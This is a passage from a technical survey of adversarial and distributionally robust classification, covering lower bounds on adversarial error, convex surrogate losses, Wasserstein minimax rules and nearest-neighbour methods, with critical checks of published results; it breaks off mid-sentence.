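A *conflict set* contains examples of different classes that the attacker can move to a common point. The constraint is necessary because the label probabilities at that point add up to 1. It is also sufficient, because at each point a classifier can give every class the largest $q_v$ among the examples of that class that the attacker can move there, and distribute any remaining probability arbitrarily.

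In the earlier triangle, with sides of length 1 and one example of each of three classes at its corners, any two examples can meet but all three can't when $\varepsilon$ is between 0.5 and 0.577. The best solution is then $q_v=\tfrac12$ for each, so half of the items are misclassified. A rule with fixed labels can protect only one of the three examples, so its error is 2/3. Randomisation therefore helps with three classes, though it does not with two. From 0.577 on, all three examples can meet at the centre, and the smallest error rises to 2/3 per item. Dai and colleagues print the corresponding values, 1/2 and 1/3, as losses, but they are probabilities of a correct answer.

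García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2022), in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification*, formulate the problem from the attacker's side. Each class has a total mass equal to its share of all items. The attacker moves these masses within the permitted distance to minimise the total mass of $\lambda$, the smallest measure that covers all of them. The mass of $\lambda$ at a point is the largest mass that any class has there, so its total is the accuracy of the best rule against the moved distributions. In the triangle, each class can send half of its mass of 1/3 to each of the two nearest edge midpoints. Each midpoint then holds 1/6 from each of two classes, so $\lambda$ has a total mass of $3\times\tfrac16=\tfrac12$, which matches the linear program.

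García Trillos and colleagues call this a generalised barycenter problem and rewrite it as a *multimarginal* transport problem, which uses groups with at most one point from each class instead of pairs. Finding an optimal attack requires considering only such groups of original points. They prove the equivalence for bounded perturbations when closed balls in the feature space are compact, and for attacks whose cost increases with distance.

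Ten classes with 100 examples each have about $10^{20}$ potential conflict sets, so Dai and colleagues keep only the sets with at most $m$ examples. Dropping constraints can only raise the accuracy, so the result is still a valid lower bound on the error. It is also the exact answer to an easier problem, in which the attacker has to give the classifier a list of $m$ classes that includes the true one. In the triangle, $m=2$ gives a bound of 1/2 even when all three examples can meet. On image data, for attack sizes used in practice, the truncated bound came close to an upper bound on the optimal error, so truncation lost little. Combining the bounds for all pairs of classes gave a much looser bound.

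### Other losses

*Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (García Trillos and García Trillos, 2025) extends the theory to convex losses such as *cross-entropy*, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the rule gives to the correct label. For bounded perturbations, the constraints stay the same, but the objective is now to minimise $-\sum_vp_v\log q_v$.

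In the six-point example, the solution is $q_v=\tfrac12$ for 0, 1, 1.5 and 2.2, and $q_v=1$ for the other two points, with a cross-entropy of $\tfrac46\log2\approx0.46$. It also has the smallest possible adversarial error, 2/6. The earlier rule that misclassifies 1 and 1.5 under attack has the same adversarial error, but its cross-entropy is infinite because it then gives their correct labels probability zero. Since $-\log q\ge1-q$, the lower bound on the error is always a lower bound on the cross-entropy too, but here it is only 0.33, compared with the optimal 0.46.

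The paper also treats a family of losses between cross-entropy and counting errors, and tests it on 200 handwritten digits from MNIST. Limiting conflict sets to two or three classes made little difference when attacks were small. For large attacks in one of the two distances tested, the solver failed to converge for cross-entropy, but an intermediate loss still gave a better bound than counting errors.

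### Lower bounds on image datasets

Bhagoji and colleagues computed the two-class bound for classes 3 and 7 of three image datasets, with 2,000 training images per class. They limited how much the attacker could change each pixel, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the bound is zero up to a change of about 0.2. For MNIST and the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, it is almost always zero below 0.5. At 0.5 the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so no rule does better than guessing. Pydi used classes 3 and 5 and also found a bound of zero for CIFAR-10 at changes as large as 40/255, or about 0.16.

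Trained networks did far worse than the bound. According to Bhagoji and colleagues, defences for CIFAR-10 had by 2019 shown robust classification only for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, where the bound is zero. At this size, some rule classifies all of these images correctly under every permitted attack, so the networks' errors did not come from overlap between the images.

With a limit on the straight-line distance between images, the bounds become positive within the range tested, and Bhagoji and colleagues compared them with the errors of networks trained on attacked images. These errors exceeded the minimum by a gap that grew with $\varepsilon$. Training stopped converging beyond $\varepsilon=3.8$ on MNIST, 4.8 on Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 on CIFAR-10. The measured errors may be too low, because a stronger attack might have found more mistakes. Dai and colleagues later found a much larger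 gap with several classes than with two.

### Why a bound from a finite dataset can mislead

The matching formula is exact for the distributions we put into it. When these are empirical, it gives the smallest adversarial error on those examples, which on average underestimates the smallest adversarial error on the population. This is because the best rule for the population has the same expected adversarial error on a random sample as on the population, and the best rule for the sample does at least as well on that sample.

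The difference can be as large as 1. Suppose that both classes have 100 independent features, each uniform between 0 and 1, so the labels are pure noise and no rule has a total error below 1. The sample has 2,000 examples of each class, and the attacker can change every feature by up to 0.2. The attacker can therefore make two points from different classes coincide only if they differ by at most 0.4 in every feature. Two random points are this close in one feature with probability 0.64, and in all 100 with probability $0.64^{100}\approx4\times10^{-20}$. The chance that any of the four million pairs is this close is less than one in a trillion, so the computed bound is almost certainly zero. A bound of zero on a few thousand images is therefore weak evidence that a robust classifier exists for new images.

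A positive bound is more informative. If two examples of different classes lie strictly within $2\varepsilon$ of each other, so do small regions around them, and each region has positive probability. The population minimum is then positive too, but the bound from one sample does not determine its size and can overstate it.

Pydi tries to fill the space between the examples by replacing each image with a normal distribution centred on it. For CIFAR-10 with a straight-line distance of $\varepsilon=3$, this raises the bound on the average error from 0 to 0.25 at the heaviest noise discussed, whose scale is half the mean distance between images of the two classes. The bound applies to classifying noisy images. Pydi reads it as a limit on any algorithm trained with such noise, but a classifier trained on noisy images may still face clean ones. The noise also causes errors without any attack. If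 its standard deviation is half the distance between two images, even the best rule confuses them 16% of the time.

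## Replacing the error count with a convex loss

Most classifiers in use compute a score from a formula with adjustable weights, such as a linear function or a neural network. The error count of such a classifier is hard to minimise even when the distributions are known, so designers usually minimise a convex surrogate loss instead. In a minimax problem, this substitution can change the least favourable pair as well as the classifier.

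### Where convexity is lost

Total error is linear in the label probabilities $\pi(x)$, so the problem over all randomised rules is convex. If the rule instead computes a score $s(x)$ and chooses class 1 when $s(x)\ge0$, the error count is not convex in the score. For an item of class 1, the count is 1 at scores of $-3$ and $-1$, and 0 at a score of 1. A convex function with the same values at $-3$ and 1 would be at most $\tfrac12$ at their midpoint, $-1$. The count is also constant on each side of zero, so a small change in the score's weights usually leaves it unchanged, and a gradient method has no direction to follow.

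Turning the score into a probability with a smooth S-shaped curve gives the error count a usable gradient but does not make it convex. If the loss is convex in the score and the scores are linear in the weights, the training problem is convex. A neural network's scores are not linear in its weights, so training remains non-convex even with a convex loss.

The convex loss can also lead to the wrong classifier. Le and colleagues cite a 2012 result by Shai Ben-David and others showing that the linear classifier with the smallest convex loss can misclassify almost everything, even when another linear classifier makes almost no errors.

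### Generating functions and the best score

Gao and colleagues allow any function of the features as a score. They replace the error count with a *generating function* $\ell$, which is convex, nonnegative and nondecreasing, with $\ell(0)=1$ and $\ell(t)\to0$ as $t\to-\infty$. The surrogate for the total error is

$$\Phi(s;P_1,P_2)=\mathbb{E}_{P_1}[\ell(-s(x))]+\mathbb{E}_{P_2}[\ell(s(x))].$$

Whenever the rule is wrong, the corresponding loss is at least $\ell(0)=1$, so $\Phi$ is an upper bound on the total error.

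For known distributions, we can choose the score separately at each point. Let $r=p_1/(p_1+p_2)$ be the share of class 1 at the point, and define

$$\psi(r)=\min_s\big[r\,\ell(-s)+(1-r)\,\ell(s)\big].$$

The smallest surrogate value is then $\sum_x(p_1+p_2)\,\psi(r)$. For example, with the exponential loss $\ell(t)=e^t$, the two terms are equal at the minimum, so $s=\tfrac12\log(p_1/p_2)$ and $\psi(r)=2\sqrt{r(1-r)}$.

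| Loss | $\ell(t)$ | Best score | $\psi(r)$ | Divergence $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | $e^t$ | $\tfrac12\log(p_1/p_2)$ | $2\sqrt{r(1-r)}$ | Squared Hellinger distance, $1-\sum_x\sqrt{p_1p_2}$ |
| Logistic | $\log(1+e^t)/\log2$ | $\log(p_1/p_2)$ | Entropy of $(r,1-r)$ in bits | Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two classes from their equal mixture |
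| Squared hinge | $\max\{0,1+t\}^2$ | $(p_1-p_2)/(p_1+p_2)$ | $4r(1-r)$ | Triangular discrimination, $\tfrac12\sum_x(p_1-p_2)^2/(p_1+p_2)$ |
| Hinge | $\max\{0,1+t\}$ | 1 if $p_1>p_2$, $-1$ if $p_1<p_2$ | $2\min\{r,1-r\}$ | Total variation distance |

In every row, the smallest surrogate value is $2(1-D)$, so the least favourable pair for that loss minimises $D$. Gao and colleagues print the squared-hinge score with its sign reversed. They prove that the minimum and maximum can be exchanged for Wasserstein balls. The pair can then be found with the same finite program as for the error count, but with a different concave objective.

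All four scores are positive where $p_1>p_2$ and negative where $p_1<p_2$, so each loss gives the best classifier when the two distributions are known. The losses can lead to different classifiers only when the distributions must also be found.

### How close "nearly optimal" is

Gao and colleagues describe the resulting score as nearly optimal. They prove that if some test has worst-case error below $\varepsilon<\tfrac12$ on each class, then some score has a surrogate value below $\psi(\varepsilon)$.

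To prove it, we assign the score $s>0$ to every point where the test chooses class 1, and $-s$ to every other point. A class on which the test errs with probability $e$ then has a surrogate error of $(1-e)\,\ell(-s)+e\,\ell(s)$. This grows with $e$, so it is at most $(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(-s)+\varepsilon\,\ell(s)$, and minimizing this bound over $s$ gives $\psi(\varepsilon)$.

The argument bounds the surrogate error of each class, and therefore their average, by $\psi(\varepsilon)$. But the paper defines the surrogate value as the sum over both classes, so the correct bound is $2\psi(\varepsilon)$. For example, with class distributions $(0.95,0.05)$ and $(0.05,0.95)$, the test that picks the more likely class errs with probability 0.05 on each class. The smallest sum of expected exponential losses is 0.87, while $\psi(0.05)$ is 0.44.

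| Loss | Bound on the average surrogate error at $\varepsilon=0.05$ | Resulting bound on total error | Value of $\varepsilon$ at which that bound reaches 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.44 | 0.87 | 0.067 |
| Logistic | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.110 |
| Squared hinge | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.146 |
| Hinge | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.250 |

The original test has a total error of at most 0.10, so "nearly optimal" overstates the guarantee for the exponential loss. Once $\varepsilon$ exceeds 0.067, that guarantee is no better than a constant rule's. These are only upper bounds, however, and the actual classifier may do much better.

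The hinge loss has the smallest $\psi$ of any generating function. By convexity, $\ell(s)+\ell(-s)\ge2$, so $\psi(\tfrac12)=1$. Since $\psi$ is concave and $\psi(0)=0$, we have $\psi(\varepsilon)\ge2\varepsilon$ for $0\le\varepsilon\le\tfrac12$, with equality for the hinge loss.

### Why the hinge loss is exact

For scores between $-1$ and 1, the hinge loss is twice the error probability of a randomised rule that chooses class 1 with probability $\pi(x)=(1+s(x))/2$. The loss is $1-s=2(1-\pi)$ on class 1 and $1+s=2\pi$ on class 2. Scores outside this range never help, because moving them to the nearest endpoint cannot raise either loss. So for any uncertainty sets, the minimax hinge value is twice the minimax total error, and the least favourable pairs are the same.

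The classifier still has to randomise, because choosing a fixed label from the score can double the worst-case error, as it can with minimax risk classifiers.

When Wang and Xie call the total error "highly non-convex", they mean the error of deterministic rules based on the sign of a score.

### Why other losses can select another pair

Suppose that readings are 0, 1 or 2, that class 2 produces them with probabilities $(0,0.1,0.9)$, and that we know only that the mean of class 1 is at most 0.5. A reading of 0 must come from class 1 and a reading of 2 is best assigned to class 2, but the decision at 1 depends on the loss.

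| Loss | Class 1 probability of reading 1 | Class 1 probability of reading 2 | Decision at reading 1 | Worst-case total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.100 | 0.200 | coin toss | 0.30 |
| Exponential | 0.091 | 0.205 | class 2 | 0.50 |
| Logistic | 0.077 | 0.211 | class 2 | 0.50 |
| Squared hinge | 0.075 | 0.213 | class 2 | 0.50 |

With the hinge loss, moving class 1 probability to reading 1 adds to the overlap at a constant rate until it matches the 0.1 of class 2. With the other losses, the gain shrinks gradually, so the least favourable distribution puts less than 0.1 there. Class 2 is then slightly more likely at reading 1, so a rule based on the sign of the score chooses class 2. But class 1 may have half of its probability there, which gives a total error of 0.50. Even a deterministic rule can do better, since choosing class 1 at reading 1 has a worst-case total error of 0.35.

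Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2009), in *On Surrogate Loss Functions and f-Divergences*, study how to compress features before classifying them. Like the minimax problem, this requires comparing pairs of distributions by their smallest surrogate risk. Each loss corresponds to one f-divergence, though many losses can share the same one. They prove that only losses corresponding to the total variation distance always rank pairs as the error count does. The hinge loss is one of these, but the exponential and logistic losses are not. If one pair minimises every f-divergence, as happens for Huber's contamination sets, that pair is least favourable whatever the loss.

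The exponential loss has an advantage when an item has several independent readings, because adding the scores multiplies the bounds. In the example, the worst-case exponential loss is 0.524 for each class. If we add the scores of ten readings and use the sign of the total, the error on each class is at most $0.524^{10}\approx0.0016$.

Gao and colleagues compared two of the losses on phone accelerometer data, where the task was to detect quickly when a person switched activities. Over 100 sequences, both robust detectors had shorter average delays than a standard control chart based on the mean and covariance, and the hinge detector was faster than the exponential one. Gao and colleagues consider this consistent with their theory, but the support is only indirect because the experiment measured delay over a stream of readings, while the theorem concerns the error on a single item.

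### Losses between cross-entropy and the error count

Neural networks for many classes usually train on cross-entropy. *Generalised cross-entropy* is a family of losses that connects it with the error count. If the classifier gives the correct label probability $h$, the loss is

$$\ell_\beta=\beta\big(1-h^{1/\beta}\big),\qquad\beta\ge1.$$

At $\beta=1$ the loss is $1-h$, the error of a randomised rule, and it approaches the cross-entropy $-\log h$ as $\beta$ grows. Smaller values of $\beta$ make training less sensitive to wrong labels. The usual method turns scores into probabilities with softmax, which makes the loss non-convex in the scores for every finite $\beta$.

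*Minimax Generalized Cross-Entropy* restores convexity by minimising the worst-case loss over a set of distributions. The set fixes the distribution of the features and bounds a list of averages over features and labels. Duality leads to a different formula for the probabilities:

$$h(y|x)=\max\Big\{0,\;1+\frac{f_y(x)+c(x)}{\beta}\Big\}^{\beta},$$

where $f_y(x)$ is the score of label $y$ and the offset $c(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The training loss is $-f_y(x)-c(x)$ for the observed label $y$, which is convex in the scores. There is generally no explicit formula for $c(x)$, but a bisection search finds it quickly.

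For $\beta>1$, the worst-case probability of each label is proportional to $h(y|x)^{(\beta-1)/\beta}$. If the classifier gives two labels probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the worst-case probability of the more likely label is 0.90 for cross-entropy, 0.75 for $\beta=2$ and 0.65 for $\beta=1.4$. At $\beta=1$ it is 0.50, a tie like those in the earlier examples wherever the minimax rule randomised.

This also explains the resistance to wrong labels. The gradient with respect to a label's score is the label's worst-case probability, minus 1 if the label is the observed one. If the classifier gives the observed label a probability of only 0.1, the gradient for that label's score has size 0.90 under cross-entropy but 0.65 at $\beta=1.4$, so training raises the score less strongly and a wrong label does less damage.

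At $\beta=1$, the minimax rule can give a label probability 1 even when the worst-case distribution does not, although the paper says otherwise. For example, if we know only that a label's frequency is between 0.6 and 0.8, the minimax rule always chooses that label, but the label's worst-case frequency is 0.6.

Since $1-h\le\ell_\beta$, the usual minimax guarantee also bounds the randomised classifier's error. The two losses differ by at most $\beta-1$, so a smaller $\beta$ gives a tighter bound. The network experiments used margins of only $10^{-5}$ standard deviations around each average, chosen for accuracy. The standard error of an average over 45,000 images is about 0.005 standard deviations, much larger than these margins, so sets this small give no firm guarantee.

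The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with calibration error in brackets. Calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies. Both versions of generalised cross-entropy use validation data to choose $\beta$.

| Dataset and share of corrupted labels | Minimax version | Usual version | Cross-entropy | Minimax error count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, none | 91.0 (5.5) | 90.6 (6.1) | 90.8 (5.7) | 89.3 (73.0) |
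| CIFAR-10, 40% | 83.5 (12.2) | 83.8 (13.0) | 77.3 (25.3) | 82.6 (68.3) |
| CIFAR-100, none | 64.4 (22.2) | 64.8 (22.9) | 64.7 (22.2) | 62.2 (60.5) |
| CIFAR-100, 40% | 52.7 (23.5) | 51.4 (37.2) | 42.3 (6.1) | 42.0 (60.5) |

Across four datasets and three noise levels, the minimax version was the most accurate in seven of the twelve comparisons and the usual version in the other five, often by small margins. The evidence on calibration is stronger, since the minimax version had a lower calibration error than the usual one in eleven of the twelve. With $\beta$ fixed at 1.4, it also learned faster, and it was clearly more accurate on WebVision, a set of web images with naturally noisy labels. The fixed setting may explain part of that advantage, since the accuracy gap was small on the datasets where $\beta$ was tuned for both methods.

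### When a surrogate ranks classifiers wrongly

Designers also use surrogates to compare finished classifiers. Le and colleagues examine this for Wasserstein balls around the data in which items keep their labels. They find that the error count, up to a positive factor and a constant for each label, is the only loss whose worst-case value always ranks classifiers in the same order as worst-case error.

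Even the hinge loss fails this test, although it gives the exact minimax error. The two results are consistent because the earlier one compares pairs of distributions after optimising the score for each pair, while this one compares fixed scores.

The ranking can be almost completely wrong. Suppose there are two labels and classifier A gives the correct one a probability of 0.51 everywhere. A never errs, and its cross-entropy is 0.67 under every distribution. Classifier B gives the correct label a probability near 1 everywhere except at one point, where it gives 0.49. If all the data lie at a distance from which the attacker can move at most 90% of the probability to that point, B has a worst-case error of 0.90. But its worst-case cross-entropy is only $0.9\times0.71\approx0.64$, so B ranks above A. Le and colleagues prove that such examples exist at every positive radius for cross-entropy,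 the hinge loss and many other losses, with a gap in worst-case error as close to 1 as we like.

An attacker who maximises a surrogate loss can also miss inputs that cause errors. With ten labels, an input whose correct label has probability 0.20 and whose other labels have about 0.09 each is classified correctly, with a cross-entropy of 1.61. Another input, whose correct label has probability 0.49 and one wrong label 0.51, is misclassified, but its cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker who maximises cross-entropy would choose the first input and cause no error.

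The proposed remedy separates the search for damaging inputs from the allocation of probability. For each correctly classified item, the algorithm follows the gradient that raises a rival label's score relative to the correct one. Once the predicted label changes, bisection finds a misclassified input closer to the original. A linear program with the error count as its objective then sets how much of each item's probability to move. The result is a lower bound on the worst-case error, because a better search might find closer mistakes. The remedy improves the evaluation of a classifier but not its training.

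The table gives the percentage accuracy of one network per dataset after an attack. The ball has order 2, so the budget limits the average squared distance moved. Lower numbers mean a stronger attack.

| Dataset | Existing Wasserstein attack | Same attack with candidates refined and probabilities optimised | New search with probabilities optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.7 | 31.4 | 25.2 |
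| CIFAR-100 | 14.5 | 8.1 | 4.1 |
| ImageNet | 15.3 | 8.3 | 2.7 |

Some of the improvement comes from changes other than using the error count. The optimised version of the existing attack also had candidates from a search with four times the budget, and the bisection step alone lowered average accuracy by 3 to 20 points across the attacks and datasets at orders 1 and 2. When the limit applies to each item separately, there is no shared budget to allocate, and optimising the probabilities changed accuracy by at most 0.06 points.

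Le and colleagues also looked for cases where cross-entropy ranks trained networks wrongly. They compared a reference CIFAR-10 network with eight others on the full test set. One of the eight had higher accuracy under attack than the reference network but also higher cross-entropy, for all three kinds of ball tested. For each of the eight pairs, they also found a single image on which the network with the lower cross-entropy was wrong and the other was right, even under attack. They selected these images to show that the effect occurs in real networks, so we can't infer from them how often it occurs.

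## Classifying new points and computing at larger scale

The linear program for Wasserstein balls returns two least favourable distributions and a rule, but only at the training points. Most new points match no training example, so both distributions give them probability zero, and comparing the two does not determine their labels.

### Limits on the rule between training points

The dual formula moves each training example to the point where the loss minus the transport penalty is largest. It also shows which values of the rule are safe at a new point $x$. A value is safe if no training example would have a larger difference at $x$ than at its current destination.

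Take the smoothed minimax rule from the Lipschitz formula, which changes by at most the common price $\lambda$ per unit of distance. Under this rule, staying in place is already a best choice for every example. A class 1 example $x_i$ gains nothing from moving to $x$ if $1-\pi(x)-\lambda c(x_i,x)\le1-\pi(x_i)$, and a similar condition holds for class 2. Together these conditions require $\ell(x)\le\pi(x)\le u(x)$, with

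$$\ell(x)=\max\Big\{0,\max_{i\text{ in class }1}\big[\pi(x_i)-\lambda c(x,x_i)\big]\Big\},\qquad u(x)=\min\Big\{1,\min_{j\text{ in class }2}\big[\pi(x_j)+\lambda c(x,x_j)\big]\Big\}.$$

The limits never cross, because the triangle inequality gives $\pi(x_i)-\pi(x_j)\le\lambda c(x_i,x_j)\le\lambda c(x,x_i)+\lambda c(x,x_j)$. Xie and colleagues prove that any rule between the limits has the same worst-case error over the full balls as it has on the training points. (Their theorem also covers rules that are not smoothed. Its printed upper limit evaluates the rule at the wrong point, but the proof has the correct form.)

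In the example with class 1 at $-2$, class 2 at 1 and 3, and both radii equal to 1, the probability of choosing class 1 is 1, 0.4 and 0 at the three examples and can change by at most 0.2 per unit of distance. Between $-2$ and 3, the upper and lower limits both equal $0.6-0.2x$, so the rule must be a straight line. Outside that interval, the limits differ. At $x=-4$ they allow any probability from 0.6 to 1, and at $x=5$ any from 0 to 0.4. More than 5 units from every example, the limits are 0 and 1, so any probability is allowed. With many features, a new point rarely lies on a line between two examples, so the limits usually allow a range of probabilities.

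To choose a value within the range, Xie and colleagues use *kernel smoothing*. They replace the probability at each training point with a small bump $G_h$ of width $h$, centred on that point:

$$P_k^h(x)=\sum_{l=1}^nP_k^*(x_l)\,G_h(x-x_l).$$

The smoothed distributions have densities everywhere, so the designer can choose the class with the higher density and then clip the result to the interval from $\ell(x)$ to $u(x)$. In the example, the least favourable distributions differ by 0.4 at $-2$, by 0 at 1 and by $-0.4$ at 3. With a normal bump of any width, the smoothed densities are therefore equal at $x=0.5$, halfway between $-2$ and 3. Without clipping, the result is a sharp threshold at 0.5, which an adversary can exploit by moving probability just across it, but clipping turns the threshold back into the straight line.

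### Votes from the nearest neighbours

Zhu and colleagues label new items with a nearest-neighbour rule called Dr.k-NN. It has two steps:

1. Solve the program for $M$ classes. This gives every training example $x_i$ a weight $P_m^*(x_i)$ for each class $m$.
2. Find the $k$ training examples nearest to the new item, add up their weights class by class, and choose the class with the largest sum.

In Dr.k-NN, each example votes for every class, not only its own as in ordinary $k$-nearest-neighbour classification. This reduces the influence of outliers. If a class 1 example lies among class 2 examples, the worst case moves class 2 probability a short distance onto it until its weights for the two classes are equal and cancel in the vote.

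The number of neighbours $k$ has to stay well below the number of training examples $n$. Each class's weights add up to 1, so if $k=n$ every class receives the same total and the classes tie on every item.

Zhu and colleagues prove that the rule attains the minimax error with $k=1$ and suitable tie-breaking. But their uncertainty sets contain only distributions on the training points, and their main experiments use $k=5$. The three-point example shows how much the restriction to training points can leave out. The table compares four ways of extending a rule from the training points to the whole line.

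| Rule on the line | Worst-case total error, training points only | Worst-case total error, full balls |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line from $-2$ to 3, within the limits | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Dr.k-NN with $k=1$ | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Threshold at 0.5 (unclipped smoothing, or Dr.k-NN with $k=2$) | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| Training label of the nearest example | 0.67 | 1.24 |

The nearest-neighbour rules do badly because their predictions switch halfway between training points. Class 1 probability at $-2$ must move 3 units to reach the next training point, but only 1.5 units to reach where the nearest neighbour changes. Over the full balls, no deterministic rule in this example has a worst-case total error below 1, the error of a constant rule.

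This means that the value of the linear program is a guarantee for the rule in use only if that rule respects the limits. Nearest-neighbour voting may still classify ordinary data well.

### Learning the features as well

Distances between raw images say little about what the images show, so Zhu and colleagues also train a neural network to compute the features. The linear program becomes the last layer of the network:

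1. Draw a small set of examples that includes every class.
2. Compute their features with the current network, and the distances between them.
3. Solve the linear program for these examples.
4. Differentiate the solution with respect to the features, and adjust the network.

The fourth step is possible because the solution of a convex program usually changes smoothly with its inputs. The derivative of the optimal value is easy to find. If the distance between two training points grows slightly, the worst-case error falls at a rate equal to the Lagrange multiplier on the transport constraint times the probability moved between them. Training therefore pushes apart the examples between which the worst case moves probability. In the three-point example, the multiplier is 0.2, and the worst case moves 1/3 from $-2$ to 1 in class 1 and 1/6 from 1 to $-2$ in class 2, so the rate is $0.2\times\tfrac12=0.1$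 per unit of distance.

A network that doubles every distance has the same effect as halving the radius. Unless the scale of the features is limited, the network can reduce the error without separating the classes any better.

The paper's training objective seems to have the wrong sign. It minimises $J=\sum_i\max_mP_m^*(x_i)$ over the network's weights, but the worst-case error is $M-J$, so lowering $J$ would make the classes harder to tell apart. The published features do separate the classes, which suggests that the mistake is in the text rather than the experiments.

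Solving many small programs keeps the computation for each one low, but each value is the minimax error for a handful of examples, not for the whole dataset. For larger training sets, Zhu and colleagues also describe a truncated version that keeps only the examples where the minimax rule is least certain, about 20% of them in their illustration on handwritten digits. This speeds up the search for neighbours, but the designer must still compute the rule at every training point to decide which ones to keep.

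### Experiments with a handful of examples

Around 2020, Xie and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues ran experiments with very small training sets. Both groups chose the radii by cross-validation.

Xie and colleagues first drew ten examples per class in 100 dimensions. Each class was an equal mixture of two normal clusters with unit variance. The class 1 clusters were centred at the point whose coordinates are all 0.4 and at its negative. The class 2 centres were the same, except that half of the coordinates had the opposite sign. The table gives average error rates over 500 trials, for one observation per item and for a majority vote over ten observations.

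| Method | One observation | Ten observations |
|---|---|---|
| Wasserstein minimax test | 21.5% | 5.8% |
| Fitted Gaussian mixture | 25.9% | 8.5% |
| Kernel support vector machine | 35.6% | 26.4% |
| Three-layer neural network | 41.6% | 32.7% |
| Logistic regression | 49.3% | 48.7% |

Logistic regression could not do well here because both classes are symmetric with mean zero, so no linear rule separates them. The Gaussian mixture is a more informative comparison. It has the right form, but there were too few examples to estimate it. All the methods did far worse than the optimal rule for the true distributions, which would misclassify about 0.5% of single observations.

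If the worst-case total error is below one half, the error of the majority vote is also guaranteed to fall exponentially with the number of observations. For instance, with a worst-case total error of 0.3 and eleven independent observations, the vote is wrong with probability at most 7.8% on either class.

On MNIST handwritten digits, with five training images per class, the minimax test had an error rate of 35.7%, compared with 36.7% for a support vector machine and 37.3% for logistic regression. The paper calls this a significant improvement, but the gap to the support vector machine is one percentage point and the paper reports no measure of spread. A third experiment used accelerometer data like those of Gao and colleagues. At each moment, the test solved a new optimization problem, with the ten readings before and the ten after as the two classes. It also detected changes of activity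 faster than a standard control chart.

Zhu and colleagues compared Dr.k-NN with nine alternatives, including a truncated version of Dr.k-NN. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Dr.k-NN and four of the alternatives. In each cell, the first number is for five training examples per class and the second is for ten (eight for lung cancer).

| Task | Dr.k-NN | Plain k-NN on the learned features | Prototypical network | MetaOptNet | Kernel smoothing |
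|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 classes | 83.8 / 95.9 | 79.2 / 79.8 | 74.2 / 84.2 | 72.5 / 84.3 | 77.7 / 87.3 |
| MNIST, 5 classes | 74.6 / 83.1 | 54.6 / 55.1 | 67.1 / 75.9 | 65.8 / 79.0 | 55.9 / 57.9 |
| mini-ImageNet, 2 classes | 75.2 / 78.6 | 73.8 / 74.2 | 71.0 / 72.5 | 73.2 / 74.1 | 59.3 / 60.1 |
| mini-ImageNet, 5 classes | 30.6 / 35.8 | 49.0 / 48.6 | 29.6 / 34.8 | 25.5 / 36.3 | 27.2 / 27.8 |
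| CIFAR-10, 2 classes | 70.7 / 72.8 | 68.9 / 69.1 | 65.1 / 66.4 | 70.2 / 71.3 | 64.2 / 66.1 |
| CIFAR-10, 5 classes | 30.9 / 31.1 | 49.2 / 49.4 | 25.4 / 25.9 | 25.7 / 29.8 | 27.2 / 28.2 |
| Omniglot, 2 classes | 76.5 / 85.0 | 72.5 / 75.1 | 76.9 / 83.6 | 74.2 / 75.5 | 52.0 / 56.5 |
| Omniglot, 5 classes | 46.5 / 58.0 | 44.5 / 49.5 | 44.8 / 53.2 | 41.2 / 45.3 | 24.0 / 28.5 |
| Lung cancer, 3 classes | 66.7 / 70.4 | 66.4 / 69.1 | 63.2 / 64.4 | 63.8 / 64.2 | 36.7 / 37.0 |
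| COVID-19 scans, 2 classes | 73.4 / 75.2 | 70.1 / 71.0 | 72.9 / 74.4 | 71.3 / 73.9 | 58.2 / 60.4 |

Dr.k-NN is the most accurate method in 15 of the 20 comparisons in the paper's table, although the paper says it outperforms the other methods on all datasets. In four of the other five, on the five-class versions of mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-10, plain $k$-nearest neighbours on the same learned features beats it by 13 to 18 points. These four results may be errors, because every other method scores below 37% on these tasks and plain $k$-nearest neighbours trails Dr.k-NN everywhere else. If they are correct, the robust weights reduced accuracy considerably on the two hardest tasks.

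Some of the other gaps are too small to interpret. Zhu and colleagues report 95% confidence intervals of up to 8 percentage points for their method. The lung cancer data cover only 32 patients, so training on eight from each of three classes leaves eight for testing. Prototypical networks and MetaOptNet were also at a disadvantage because they normally learn from many other classes first, but here they had only a small network and the few training examples.

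The kernel smoothing column gives results for a method that smooths the least favourable distributions without the clipping that Xie and colleagues apply. Its accuracy depended heavily on the width of the bumps, while Dr.k-NN was insensitive to $k$.

### When the sample can stand in for the whole space

For two classes and randomised rules, restricting the distributions to the training points does not change the minimax error. In *Distributionally Robust Universal Classification*, Chen and Xie study deterministic rules, for which the same restriction does change it. They use a single Wasserstein ball of radius $\theta$ around the joint distribution of features and labels, where changing an item's label adds a fixed amount $\kappa$ to the distance. Their "universal" class of rules contains every measurable function from features to labels. Their risk is the average error over items.

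Restricting the distributions to the sample leaves the adversary fewer options, so the minimax value on the sample is a lower bound on the value over the whole space. Chen and Xie prove that, at a fixed radius, the gap vanishes as the number of examples grows. To extend a rule beyond the sample, they give each new point the label of its nearest training example. With few examples, a training point may be much closer to where this rule switches labels than to the nearest training point with another label, as in the three-point example. Once examples fill the space densely, the two distances are almost the same.

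For radii below $\kappa/M$, the value on the sample is at least the Bayes error in the limit of many examples, and it approaches the Bayes error if the radius is then made small. The order of these steps matters because, if the radius is less than $1/n$ times the smallest distance between examples, the best rule on the sample just repeats the training labels.

The claim in the paper's subtitle, that the method bypasses the curse of dimensionality, applies only to the computation. For normal classes with $d$ features, the sample size that guarantees an error of at most $\eta$ in the value grows like $\eta^{-(2d+2)}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Halving $\eta$ multiplies this sample size by 64 with two features and by about four million with ten. The guarantee gives a sufficient sample size, so fewer examples may be enough in practice.

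On the sample, the best deterministic rule solves

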